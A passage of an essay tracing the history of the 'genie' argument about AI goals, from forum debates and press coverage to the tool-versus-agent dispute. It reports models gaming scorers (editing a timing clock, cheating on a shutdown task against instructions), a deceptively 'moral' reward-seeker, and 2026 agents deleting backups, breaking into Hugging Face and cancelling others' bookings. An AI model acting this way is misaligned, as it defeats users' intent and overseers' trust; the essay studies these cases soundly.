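That is a useful correction to the fairy tales, but it doesn't remove the danger. A model of cells can't show whether the drug causes unbearable pain. One commenter pointed out that some goals need no understanding of people. A programmer could tell an AI in formal terms to prove a theorem, using whatever resources it found in the outside world. Minsky had worried about such a machine in 2000. Its makers never express a wish in English, so its ability to understand English wouldn't help them.

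### The nanny with the dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore of Wells College made the most thorough attack on the genie stories in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014). The title refers to a scenario in *The New Yorker* in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip. Loosemore thought the story contradicted itself, because it requires a machine that is intelligent enough to be unstoppable but also believes that benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this.

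Hibbard had made a similar complaint about smiley faces in 2006, but Loosemore tried to explain where the contradiction came from. He blamed a hidden assumption, the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which holds that once the AI has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning might be wrong. But a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. Loosemore thought that if the programmers told it the drip was a perfect example of a mistake caused by such flaws, it would have to answer "I don't care" for the story to work.

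A forum reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, accepts that answer but denies that it involves infallibility. The machine would listen to the protest and understand that its programmers now saw its goal as a mistake, but it wouldn't have been built to want what they want.

The reply is right, because the machine could have two different doubts. It might wonder whether the drip produces the kind of happiness its goal refers to, and evidence on this could change its plans. It might also wonder whether its programmers meant something else by happiness, but it could become certain that they did and still rank every plan exactly as before. Loosemore showed that a clever machine would doubt its beliefs, but he also needed to show that it would treat other people's objections to its goal as a reason to change the goal.

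Loosemore had a better argument about what he called checking code, which compares the AI's motives with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had thought this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before asking them. They were describing different instructions. Yudkowsky's AI maximises a quantity, so it can always gain by going further, while Loosemore's follows a rule about what must happen first. The rule is safer if it counts persuading the programmers as an action. Otherwise, the machine could follow the rule and still influence their answer.

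Loosemore also argued that the nightmare scenarios applied to only one kind of design, in which an AI stores its goals as explicit statements and calculates how well each state of the world satisfies them. He preferred what he called swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy a large number of weak constraints. The same process would produce the system's goals and its thoughts, so context would influence both. He remarked that nobody had built a human-level mind of the first kind, while about seven billion people already had minds of the second kind.

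Modern neural networks are much closer to the swarm than to the logical machine, so Loosemore picked the right sort of technology. But people, his seven billion examples of this sort of mind, can know what others want and still do something else. He also predicted that even a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction and turn itself into a safe swarm. That seems too hopeful. A machine that distrusts its reasoning has a motive to reason more carefully, but it would do so to pursue the goal it already has.

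### Knowing without caring

Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in September 2013, in an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. The essay's title became the standard reply to the objection.

Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand our wishes, perhaps better than we do. But he argued that programmers have to write the AI's goals at the beginning, when it is only a "seed" and can't yet understand an instruction such as "do what I really mean". They must therefore translate that instruction into code correctly themselves, which is the problem they hoped to leave to the machine. If they get it slightly wrong, the superintelligence that grows from the seed will see the mistake but have no reason to correct it.

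He also doubted that defining what people mean would be easier than defining what they want, since "meaning" might turn out to be thousands of unrelated problems. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky added that many flawed designs would seem to work while the AI was less capable than people. For example, an AI rewarded by the press of a button might claim that the button had taught it to be moral, because the claim would keep the rewards coming. It would stop pretending once it could seize the button.

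The answer depends largely on the order in which an AI gains its abilities. Bensinger assumed that an AI would learn to understand us only when it was close to being too powerful to correct. If it learned much earlier, programmers could use that understanding while they could still correct the AI.

### What language models changed

Understanding did come earlier. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that people at MIRI should therefore think the task somewhat easier than they used to. His evidence was GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he intended rather than what he had literally said.

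Barnett's claim was about value specification, which he described as producing an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could. He thought language models were well on the way to providing one. A function we can consult is more useful than an AI that merely understands us, which might lie or say nothing. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He also knew that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding them, and he asked readers several times not to think he was saying otherwise.

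Barnett offered good evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard. Nate Soares of MIRI had written in 2016 that it would be "no easy task" to extract preferences safely from a model of a human. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the Disney version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse has the broom fill a cauldron, and called it fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he mentioned was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at filling cauldrons.

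Barnett also suggested a reason MIRI had been too pessimistic. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." Anyone who believed that would expect little time between the first machine that could follow a request and the first that could take over. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that machines would handle language so well so early.

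One reply to Yudkowsky in the later discussion said that AI had come to understand us before it was capable enough to kill us, so developers could use that understanding as a target in training. Previously, it had seemed that an AI would have to understand us before it could care about us, and that any AI able to understand us would already be capable enough to kill us. The reply added that a system could meet the training target by actually caring or by deception.

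### Two readings of one story

Barnett and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from the burning building. Barnett saw the story as a problem of specification. The post explains the explosion to the user with the line "You failed to ask for what you really wanted." Barnett took the task to be getting all the judgements the user would make into the wish. If that is the task, a language model that makes roughly the same judgements is real progress.

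Yudkowsky could point to a different sentence, which says that a safe genie "must share the same values that led you to make the wish". He told his critics that he had always expected superintelligences to know everything relevant about human preferences. This fits his May 2024 note that the post was about a machine's goals, not its knowledge.

Yudkowsky's 2007 post can't settle this, because the Outcome Pump has no values apart from its settings, so stating a wish to it also gives it a motive. A language model can describe a good outcome whether or not it is motivated to bring one about. Yudkowsky is right that his post didn't predict that machines would misunderstand us. But the post did influence people who thought the wish itself would be nearly impossible to write, and Barnett's evidence counts against that belief.

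Yudkowsky made up a figure for the information needed, 13,333 bits, and said that anything between a hundred and a billion would be much the same problem. Nothing in the post ruled out, he wrote, that getting the bits into the machine's preferences might be as easy as having people type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. That is about one typed page of data, which is surprisingly little for a story famous for showing how complicated our wishes are. The difficulty then lies in getting any wish at all into the right part of the machine, rather than in the wish's length.

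It also makes complexity less important to the larger argument. A commenter in a later exchange observed that if we had no control over an AI's goals, we couldn't give it even simple values. If those values took only 100 bits to specify, a random choice would be right about once in a million trillion trillion tries. If we had good control, 13,333 bits might not be a great obstacle. Complexity would matter most if developers had partial control, enough to give a machine a simple goal but not a complicated one.

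Barnett thought a legible function would provide some of that control. Developers could make an AI care about the function's output, which is much easier to point to than something as complicated as human values. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because something physical has to produce the output. If a person presses a button to approve each result, a machine that experiments will discover that it can also get the button pressed by drugging the person or building a robot to press it.

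A comment on *Using computers to find a cure* suggested a way to limit this danger for the Outcome Pump. You wish for somebody to press a button marked "satisfied", and you arrange for a long run of sixes on a die to press it as well. Ten sixes in a row come up about once in 60 million attempts. Suppose that your mother can't be rescued, and that a falling beam would hit the button once in a billion times. The pump is then about 17 times as likely to give you the sixes as the beam, so you probably survive. If your mother has a one-in-ten chance of rescue, her rescue is far more likely than either.

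The die works because the pump favours whatever was most likely to begin with. A machine that makes plans could look for the most dependable way to get the button pressed, and it might load the die. Barnett answered that people can usually judge such a machine's plan more easily than they can invent one, and that they can use other AI tools to help. He expected human supervisors to stay in control nearly all the time. Yudkowsky didn't, and neither had a measurement that would settle the question.

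Other critics thought that even "knows but doesn't care" was out of date, since language models follow instructions as well as understand them. One admitted that a model asked for a poem that doesn't rhyme might still write one that does, though it probably knew the user didn't want that. Another proposed a test for the distinction. Under this test, a system knows how to behave if it behaves well when given a strong enough incentive, and it cares if it behaves well under the sort of instructions people actually give. By that standard, language models care most of the time.

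### Is the problem solved?

In January 2025 a LessWrong member asked this question in *Is hidden complexity of wishes problem solved*. The member pointed out that if you ask a language model how to save your grandmother from a burning house, it won't suggest blowing the house up. The member conceded that good advice isn't the same as a robot that could carry her out as safely as a firefighter, but wondered whether it was at least progress. A commenter noted that firefighters aren't perfectly safe either, because opening a door at the wrong moment can let in fresh air and make a burning building explode.

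Both people who answered the question said no. JBlack thought current methods were probably adequate for problems whose solutions appear in the training data. The story was meant for machines that can find solutions far outside human experience.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that if answering questions about our wishes in a human way were enough, an ordinary human would already be a solution. But people understand their own wishes so poorly that their answers aren't safe to optimise. He agreed that a language model avoids the problem when it solves a task the way a person would, but only while we use it that way. He imagined a huge organisation made of language models, all of which could understand that you love your grandmother. The department responsible for putting out the fire, not knowing that she is inside, might still choose to collapse the house to smother the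 flames.

Wentworth warned that scaling up the methods behind o1 in particular, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems at length, might bring the genie problem back. He pointed out that AI companies can't simply avoid such methods, because one of the main attractions of AI is that it might solve problems too hard for people.

### Models that know and cheat

Five months later, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described something close to a genie that knows what you want. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that models from several developers tried to get impossibly high scores in its tests by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task's setup. This is specification gaming, behaviour that scores well on a stated objective while defeating its purpose. People call it reward hacking when the objective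 is a training reward, but METR used that term more loosely for its tests.

For example, a task might ask for a faster program and measure the running time with a clock that the model can edit. The model could spend hours improving the program, or it could change the clock. Either would produce a good score, but changing the clock wouldn't give the user a faster program.

METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted well enough but didn't seem to share their goals. It had tested its tasks on people and on AI agents to check that the instructions were clear. The models also showed that they knew their behaviour wasn't what users intended, and they disavowed cheating when METR asked about it.

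This supports Barnett's point about understanding. A model that can recognise cheating when asked does what he wanted a value function to do, and developers might use it to catch other models that cheat. It also supports Bensinger, because a model that could condemn a shortcut still took one. Loosemore's hope that a more brain-like machine would avoid this trouble looks weaker, since these models are neural networks.

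The evidence about motivation is less clear. A model's answers to questions about its cheating are also trained behaviour, and may have little to do with what guided it during the task. The model might have been aiming for a high score, or training might have rewarded shortcuts so often that it took them out of habit, without any further aim. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems seems to make specification gaming more common. The difference matters because a habit of cheating on coding tests is a nuisance, while a general aim of getting high scores could lead a much more capable system to interfere with the people who give them.

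*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would cheat, including when told plainly not to. It used a chess task and a shutdown task adapted from the research group Palisade, a more realistic version of the shutdown task, and a research task adapted from METR. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often even when its instructions forbade it. OpenAI's o1-preview came next, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 cheated less. When a model breaks an explicit rule, its user can hardly be blamed for leaving something out of the wish. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged what counted as cheating, including in its own case, so the exact ranking deserves some caution.

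These differences also suggest that cheating isn't inevitable in intelligent machines. All five models could presumably understand the instructions, yet they cheated at different rates. The orthogonality thesis would predict this variation, and the variation also means that developers' choices have some effect.

In a reply to Yudkowsky, one critic asked what evidence would count against Yudkowsky's view. The critic described a model about as capable as a 99th-percentile human on long computer-based tasks, which lets people shut it down or modify it, generally carries out their instructions as intended, and shows no sign of blatant disobedience. A model that cheats after being told not to would fail to meet this standard, even if it were helpful the rest of the time. But that wouldn't prove Yudkowsky right, because cheating on a test is very different from taking over the world.

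The problem has continued with newer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure how capable a model is. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June 2026 results run from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how cheating is scored. METR didn't regard these figures as robust. We can't tell from the range whether the model understood its tasks or what it was trying to achieve. Anyone using such figures to judge how close an intelligence explosion might be must first decide whether a task counts as done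 when the model has only fooled the scorer.

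## How did the press and films present the danger?

Most people first encountered the idea of a dangerous machine in a film, a novel or a newspaper rather than on a mailing list. In these accounts, the machine usually rebels against people, replaces them or is used as a weapon. The danger discussed on the forums, a machine that faithfully pursues a badly stated goal, also appears in some of these accounts, but it is easy to miss.

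### Colossus, HAL and Skynet

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) appeared a year after Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine. In the novel, the American government gives a computer called Colossus permanent control of its nuclear weapons, believing that a logical, unemotional machine will keep everyone safer. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart, and the two exchange scientific theories too fast for anyone to follow. When the two countries' leaders cut the link, each computer fires a missile and refuses to stop the other's until the link is restored. Colossus then takes over the world, orders its designer to build an even more advanced computer, and assures him that people will come to love it.

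The machine carries out its makers' wish in a way they did not intend, though most readers would also call this a rebellion. A machine responsible for defence could reasonably treat politicians who can disconnect it as a threat to its mission. Its makers asked for safety and left out freedom, as did the makers of the machines in Williamson's 1947 story. The order for a better computer is a crude version of Good's loop, though people still have to build it.

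HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of its crew. The killings are usually blamed on its instructions. Garfinkel (1997) wrote in *Wired*, for HAL's fictional birthday, that the computer has to protect the passengers and also make sure that a secret mission succeeds. If those aims conflict and nobody has ranked them, HAL has to choose between them.

In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war, a plot that has much less to do with instructions. Skynet has a better reason to attack in the 1991 sequel, where its operators panic and try to switch it off. That is close to Omohundro's later argument about shutdown, except that his chess robot doesn't have to become self-aware first.

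Film-makers have a reason to prefer stories about rebellion, since a hostile machine gives the hero somebody to fight. But these stories teach viewers to watch for hatred, or for the moment when the machine becomes conscious, and a system with a badly stated goal might show neither. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky told Horgan that "AI in film is universally awful." He thought *Ex Machina* came as close to being an exception as anyone could realistically ask.

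The Extropians also shared criticism of films. In July 2001, Finney forwarded an article by Bart Kosko about Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (Finney, *Kosko on AI in L.A. Times*, 2001). Kosko thought the film raised the wrong questions, because making people more like computers would be far easier than making computers more like people.

### Bill Joy and things that copy themselves

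*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired*, treated the danger from intelligent robots as a real possibility. Joy dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998, when Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he then learned that electronics built from single molecules might keep computers improving for another thirty years. He calculated that by 2030 machines could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought was enough for an intelligent robot.

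He described several dangers, and they work in different ways:

- **Self-replication.** Robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could all copy themselves, so one accident could spread without limit.
- **Misuse.** Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but an individual might need only knowledge to release an engineered plague.
- **Dependence.** People might hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy took this passage from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.
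- **Replacement.** Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

Joy worried most about self-replication, a different runaway process from the intelligence explosion Good described. If a microscopic machine and its copies each replicated every hour, there would be more than a billion of them after thirty hours, none more intelligent than the first. Such machines could destroy the living world without any intelligence.

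Joy came closest to the genie argument when he discussed unintended consequences. Doctors overused antibiotics and bacteria became resistant, and campaigns against malarial mosquitoes produced mosquitoes that DDT didn't kill. He blamed the complexity of the systems involved, not the way anyone had stated the goal. When he wrote of a genie, he meant nuclear weapons, which had got out of the bottle before scientists organised to control them.

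Newspapers simplified the essay further. Markoff (2000), reporting on 13 March, called Joy "an unlikely prophet" whose warning broke with his industry's usual optimism. Four days later, The Register (2000) complained that sensationalists, or perhaps his company's business rivals, had seized on the Unabomber quotation when Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. In October a local New Jersey paper ran Dixon's (2000) *Manifest Technology* piece under the headline "Our Technological Future: Star Trek or Terminator?" Joy sometimes encouraged the focus on robots. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, he asked at a public event that year, "Do we want to make a robotic intelligence that exceeds us?"

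Kurzweil replied that the new technologies were inevitable. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), his rebuttal in a trade magazine, recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of giving up the research. Joy got a mixed reception on the Extropians list too. One member who heard him speak at Stanford that April thought many of his concerns were valid, but that his scaremongering seemed designed to make him famous.

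### "Making HAL Your Pal"

The forums' own argument reached the press a year later, on 19 April 2001, when Wired News published *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), an article about an early version of *Creating Friendly AI*. McCullagh explained that a sufficiently smart computer able to harm people "may decide it doesn't need us or want us around". This describes replacement by an indifferent machine, which was one of Yudkowsky's worries. The proposed remedy was to build friendliness into the machine as surely as genes are built into us, but the article doesn't explain how Yudkowsky's design was supposed to work.

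McCullagh's article says much more about Yudkowsky, then 21, who had skipped high school and college because he thought there was no time for them. Yudkowsky was offering to protect people, but McCullagh quoted an essay in which he gave his first allegiance to the Singularity, not humanity, and said that if it came to "Us or Them, I'm with Them." McCullagh also quoted an unnamed researcher who said of the treatise, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, an editor of a leading AI journal, thought that making a machine reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

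Yudkowsky emailed McCullagh the same day, and McCullagh circulated the email as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Yudkowsky liked the headline but thought the article contained too much about him and nothing specific about Friendly AI. He thought even one sentence saying that friendliness "is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do" would have intrigued people. The criticism was fair, because that point separates his proposal from Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which the article quoted in full and which most readers would have taken for the same idea.

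Several of Yudkowsky's fellow Extropians agreed with the unnamed researcher. Leitl told Yudkowsky to count him in with the "worthless speculation" party and added, "Nothing convinces better than a killer demo." He doubted the project rather than the danger, having spent the previous September arguing that a superintelligence would probably be lethal. Adrian Tymes complained that he had offered months earlier to help with the programming and was still waiting for notes. He urged Yudkowsky to publish what he had while the publicity lasted, because the project might not get another chance for years. Yudkowsky replied that the institute's only full-time worker was busy.

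The next week Matthew Gingell told Yudkowsky that discussing Friendly AI was like choosing an airbag for "an imaginary hydrogen bomb". The comparison is funny but unfair, because if somebody might build the bomb, its safety features are worth discussing before it exists. Gingell's request for the fundamentals in a hundred words or less was more reasonable, since a journalist would have needed the same thing.

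### From the Singularity Summit to Musk's demon

*Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) gave readers of the libertarian magazine *Reason* a much fuller account. Bailey had attended the Singularity Summit in San Francisco with about 600 other people. Despite its jokey headline, the article explains Good's loop and distinguishes it from Kurzweil's accelerating technology and Vinge's limit on prediction. It also reports an early version of Omohundro's argument about AI drives.

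Two of the speakers he described were worried about fixed moral rules. J. Storrs Hall asked the audience to imagine applying the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian collection of laws, to the fraud at the energy company Enron. Yudkowsky asked what values the ancient Greeks would have put into an AI, and suggested that such a machine would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery. This problem differs from the burning building because the machine might do exactly what the Greeks meant and still be terrible for everyone born later.

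Bailey ended by hoping that the Singularity Institute would build a friendly AI first. He also included doubters, such as Google's Peter Norvig, who pointed out that world economic output had grown at a steady rate for a century. Peter Voss, the founder of an AI company, wrongly predicted in the article that AI would arrive in less than ten years, and quite likely less than five.

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineers' association, devoted a special report to the Singularity. Its introduction compared believers to Christians waiting for the Rapture, and several contributors doubted that anyone understood the brain well enough to copy it. Hanson's essay, "Economics of the Singularity", gave the most concrete warning. He argued that if machines could do nearly every job, the world economy might double every month or even every week, while wages fell towards the cost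 of a machine. People who owned nothing but their labour would be in serious trouble. Machines could replace workers in this way through ordinary markets, even if people never lost control of them.

*Time* put the subject on its cover on 21 February 2011 with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Lev Grossman's article was mostly about Kurzweil and his hopes of living for ever, so it presented the intelligence explosion to millions of readers mainly as a promise of longer life. It described Good's loop but dealt with the danger briefly, remarking that it is a basic Darwinian mistake to introduce a superior form of life into your own habitat.

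The tone changed in 2014. In May the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* to warn in *The Independent* that machines might repeatedly improve their own design. They wrote that the short-term effects of AI would depend on who controlled it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone could. That December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster and humans, who evolve slowly, couldn't compete.

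Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, had called AI probably our biggest existential threat in October and compared developing it to summoning a demon. In his comparison, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but he is wrong. Like the fisherman's tale in Wiener's lecture, the image is misleading because the danger comes from a creature that is hostile from the start. Readers who knew of the danger only from such reports had heard that machines might escape human control, but not why a machine without malice would hurt anyone.

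### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how coverage had changed. They searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published since January 1986 and found just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its attitude from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. The hopes included better healthcare and education, and the concerns included job losses, military uses, machines without ethics, a harmful Singularity and loss of control.

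Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from 2009. *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers on HackerNoon, reports that the share of articles discussing AI was more than four times higher in 2016 than in 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study.

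This last figure rests on little data. The workers marked loss of control only 231 times in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, and a single worker's vote was enough to count. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on one concern, military uses, and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected didn't belong there. Requiring two votes removed all the false positives but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. If the error rate for loss of control was similar, about 187 of the 231 were genuine. Random errors wouldn't by themselves produce a rising trend, but they could change the figure substantially in a year with only a handful of cases.

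The researchers also trained a program on the newspaper paragraphs to recognise the same fear, then ran it on comments about AI posted to Reddit between 2010 and 2015. The trend there looked similar. This makes it less likely that the newspaper's trend resulted from its own editorial choices, though Reddit users also read newspapers.

The study's categories are a bigger problem than its numbers for the history of the genie argument. The workers' example of loss of control was "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios", so a rebellious robot and a bottle factory that nobody can stop would both have counted as the same fear. The study therefore can't show whether the press had begun to explain the problem of badly stated goals. Horvitz was also involved in the events whose coverage he was measuring. He had co-chaired a meeting of AI researchers on long-term risks, which was the subject of a front-page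 article in 2009, just before coverage began to rise sharply.

### After ChatGPT

Researchers have disagreed about the tone of AI coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites one study that found no negative bias in the *New York Times* between 1956 and 2018, and another that found specialist and established outlets growing gradually more negative during the 2010s. Both could be right, because they used different collections of articles. The 2024 paper's own clearest finding is that coverage rose enormously after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Almost any topic connected with AI then got more space, so the number of frightening articles would have risen even if reporters had become no more frightened.

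Some coverage does resemble the films. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes work by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who found that news outlets often presented AI as frightening, opaque and beyond human control. The same review mentions Russian research that found reporters instead stressed the benefits and played down the risks.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles from several countries into a standard list of AI risks and found that coverage of every category except privacy and security differed between countries by more than chance would explain. But the list puts machines that pursue their own goals under the same broad heading as ordinary malfunctions, so the totals don't show how much coverage each received. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) adds that earlier studies had produced mixed results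 on whether an outlet's politics affect how it presents AI.

### Genies in the news

By 2026, writers could explain the genie argument with real incidents instead of invented machines. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay for the website Lawfare, began with three from that year. In the first, a company's AI agent deleted its database and all the backups while trying to fix a problem. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face. In the third, an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

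Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, both computer security researchers, compare giving a task to an AI agent to the wish of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Midas got what he asked for, but he couldn't list every exception in advance, and they argue that nobody who gives a task to an AI agent can either. They think the main changes since the old stories are that wishes come true faster and fewer people have to agree to them first, which is close to Wiener's worry in 1959.

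The gym booking fits the argument best. The user wanted a place and got one, and other people lost theirs because the request didn't mention them. The deleted database fits less well, since an agent that destroys data while trying to fix something may just be incompetent. Raghavan and Schneier say the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to its test, which isn't what METR's investigators concluded.

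The proposed "genie coefficient" would measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. This would be useful because tests of AI usually record whether a system finished a task, not how. But someone would have to score the drift, and if developers trained their systems to get a low coefficient, it would become another proxy objective for those systems to exploit.

Raghavan and Schneier also claim that AI can't yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. That is doubtful as a general explanation, since METR found in 2025 that models could recognise that the user didn't want their own cheating.

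These accounts don't mention machines that improve themselves, and their examples don't depend on self-improvement. Newspapers covered it separately, mostly as business news, once AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their own programming AI was doing. Forum users had linked the two ideas because a machine that improved itself quickly would leave nobody time to correct a bad wish. In the gym example, the agent's user could still apologise and give back the place.

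## How did forum arguments reach universities, funders and laboratories?

A fairly small group of people spread the arguments by writing for academic books, raising money and, in some cases, founding AI companies. Several of them published their emails, meeting notes and reasons for changing their minds, so much of this history is documented. Similar ideas alone are weak evidence of the forums' influence, because Wiener had thought of the literal-minded machine decades earlier. Citations, grants and people's own accounts of what persuaded them are much better evidence.

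### From the lists to the university presses

In 2006, Hibbard used four mailing lists to attack Yudkowsky's draft chapter about smiley faces. Oxford University Press published the chapter two years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom, a former Extropian who by then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, co-edited the book.

The Singularity Institute also held a Singularity Summit every year or so from 2006 to 2012. Chalmers presented his argument about the intelligence explosion at the 2009 summit before publishing it in a philosophy journal. In 2013 Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 441-page collection with chapters by the institute's staff and replies by critics. In one reply, Colin Allen complained that Yudkowsky skips over how anyone would get to a superhuman machine. Academics were now willing to debate the institute's ideas in print, though many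 disagreed with them.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached far more readers. Bostrom makes his debt to the forums explicit by citing Yudkowsky repeatedly and thanking him. In one of the book's examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

### The donor and the sceptic

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said that the Singularity Institute first drew his attention to the problem of Friendly AI, and he became a major donor. In May 2011 he discussed the institute with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript of their phone call and the six weeks of emails that followed.

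On 15 May, Tallinn sent Karnofsky a link to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". Karnofsky answered that he knew the argument and thought it worked well against a machine designed to bring about an outcome. But he was imagining a machine that only reports, like Google Maps. It shows you a route to your destination without driving your car there, and you can ask for another route if you don't like the first.

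Karnofsky explained the idea more fully the next year in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong. A "tool" and an "agent" both first calculate from their data which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can always choose to display the result rather than act on it. Karnofsky thought practically all software worked as a tool or easily could, and he complained that the institute assumed a superhuman machine would be an agent.

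Karnofsky considered the institute's own plan far more dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if somebody switched on a machine that the institute had built and believed to be Friendly, and let it reshape the world, even if 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked the proof. His reason was that nobody would have tested the theory first. A tool would let people run experiments before they trusted an agent with anything.

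### Would anyone leave it as a tool?

Tallinn mainly replied that a tool is unstable because somebody could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the next action and carries that action out. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the tool for which messages to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also thought that competing groups would be under enormous pressure not to leave their machines idle while a person decided what to do.

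This pressure grows as machines get faster. Suppose a job takes 60 steps, the machine needs a minute for each, and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. The job takes 11 hours with checking and one hour without, so checking makes it 11 times as long. If a better machine needs only six seconds for each step, the job takes just over ten hours with checking and six minutes without, so checking makes it about 100 times as long.

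Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in 2012 that a great deal of software already acts without human approval, as when a computer rearranges its memory or a car applies stability control. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator said that at work he would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He had needed long experience and many errors to learn how to stop such programs from making a mess, and they still surprised him.

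Yudkowsky also thought that displaying a plan was harder than it sounds. If a machine proposes a stretch of DNA as a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check that it works. Designers could ask for explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs, but then the machine would be choosing its words for their effect on the user. He borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the machine tells him that he will certainly die soon. The patient kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

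This is the genie problem again, but it doesn't apply to every tool. Google Maps displays the route with the best score, and that score doesn't depend on how the driver will react to the route. The danger arises when designers reward a system for the effect of its answers, as they do when they train a chatbot to win people's approval.

Karnofsky accepted that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but he didn't think this supported the institute's case. He argued that a programmer greedy enough to release an untested agent was unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought security measures to stop such people would be better protection. He was also more worried about a person using a powerful tool to take over the world than about somebody giving it a badly chosen goal.

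### The agents of 2026

Companies have since built and sold Tallinn's master program in the form of AI agents. An agent is usually a language model inside a loop. A short program prompts the model for the next action, carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. Karnofsky was right that calculation can be separated from action, since the same model can also answer questions in a chat window, and Tallinn was right that connecting the two is easy.

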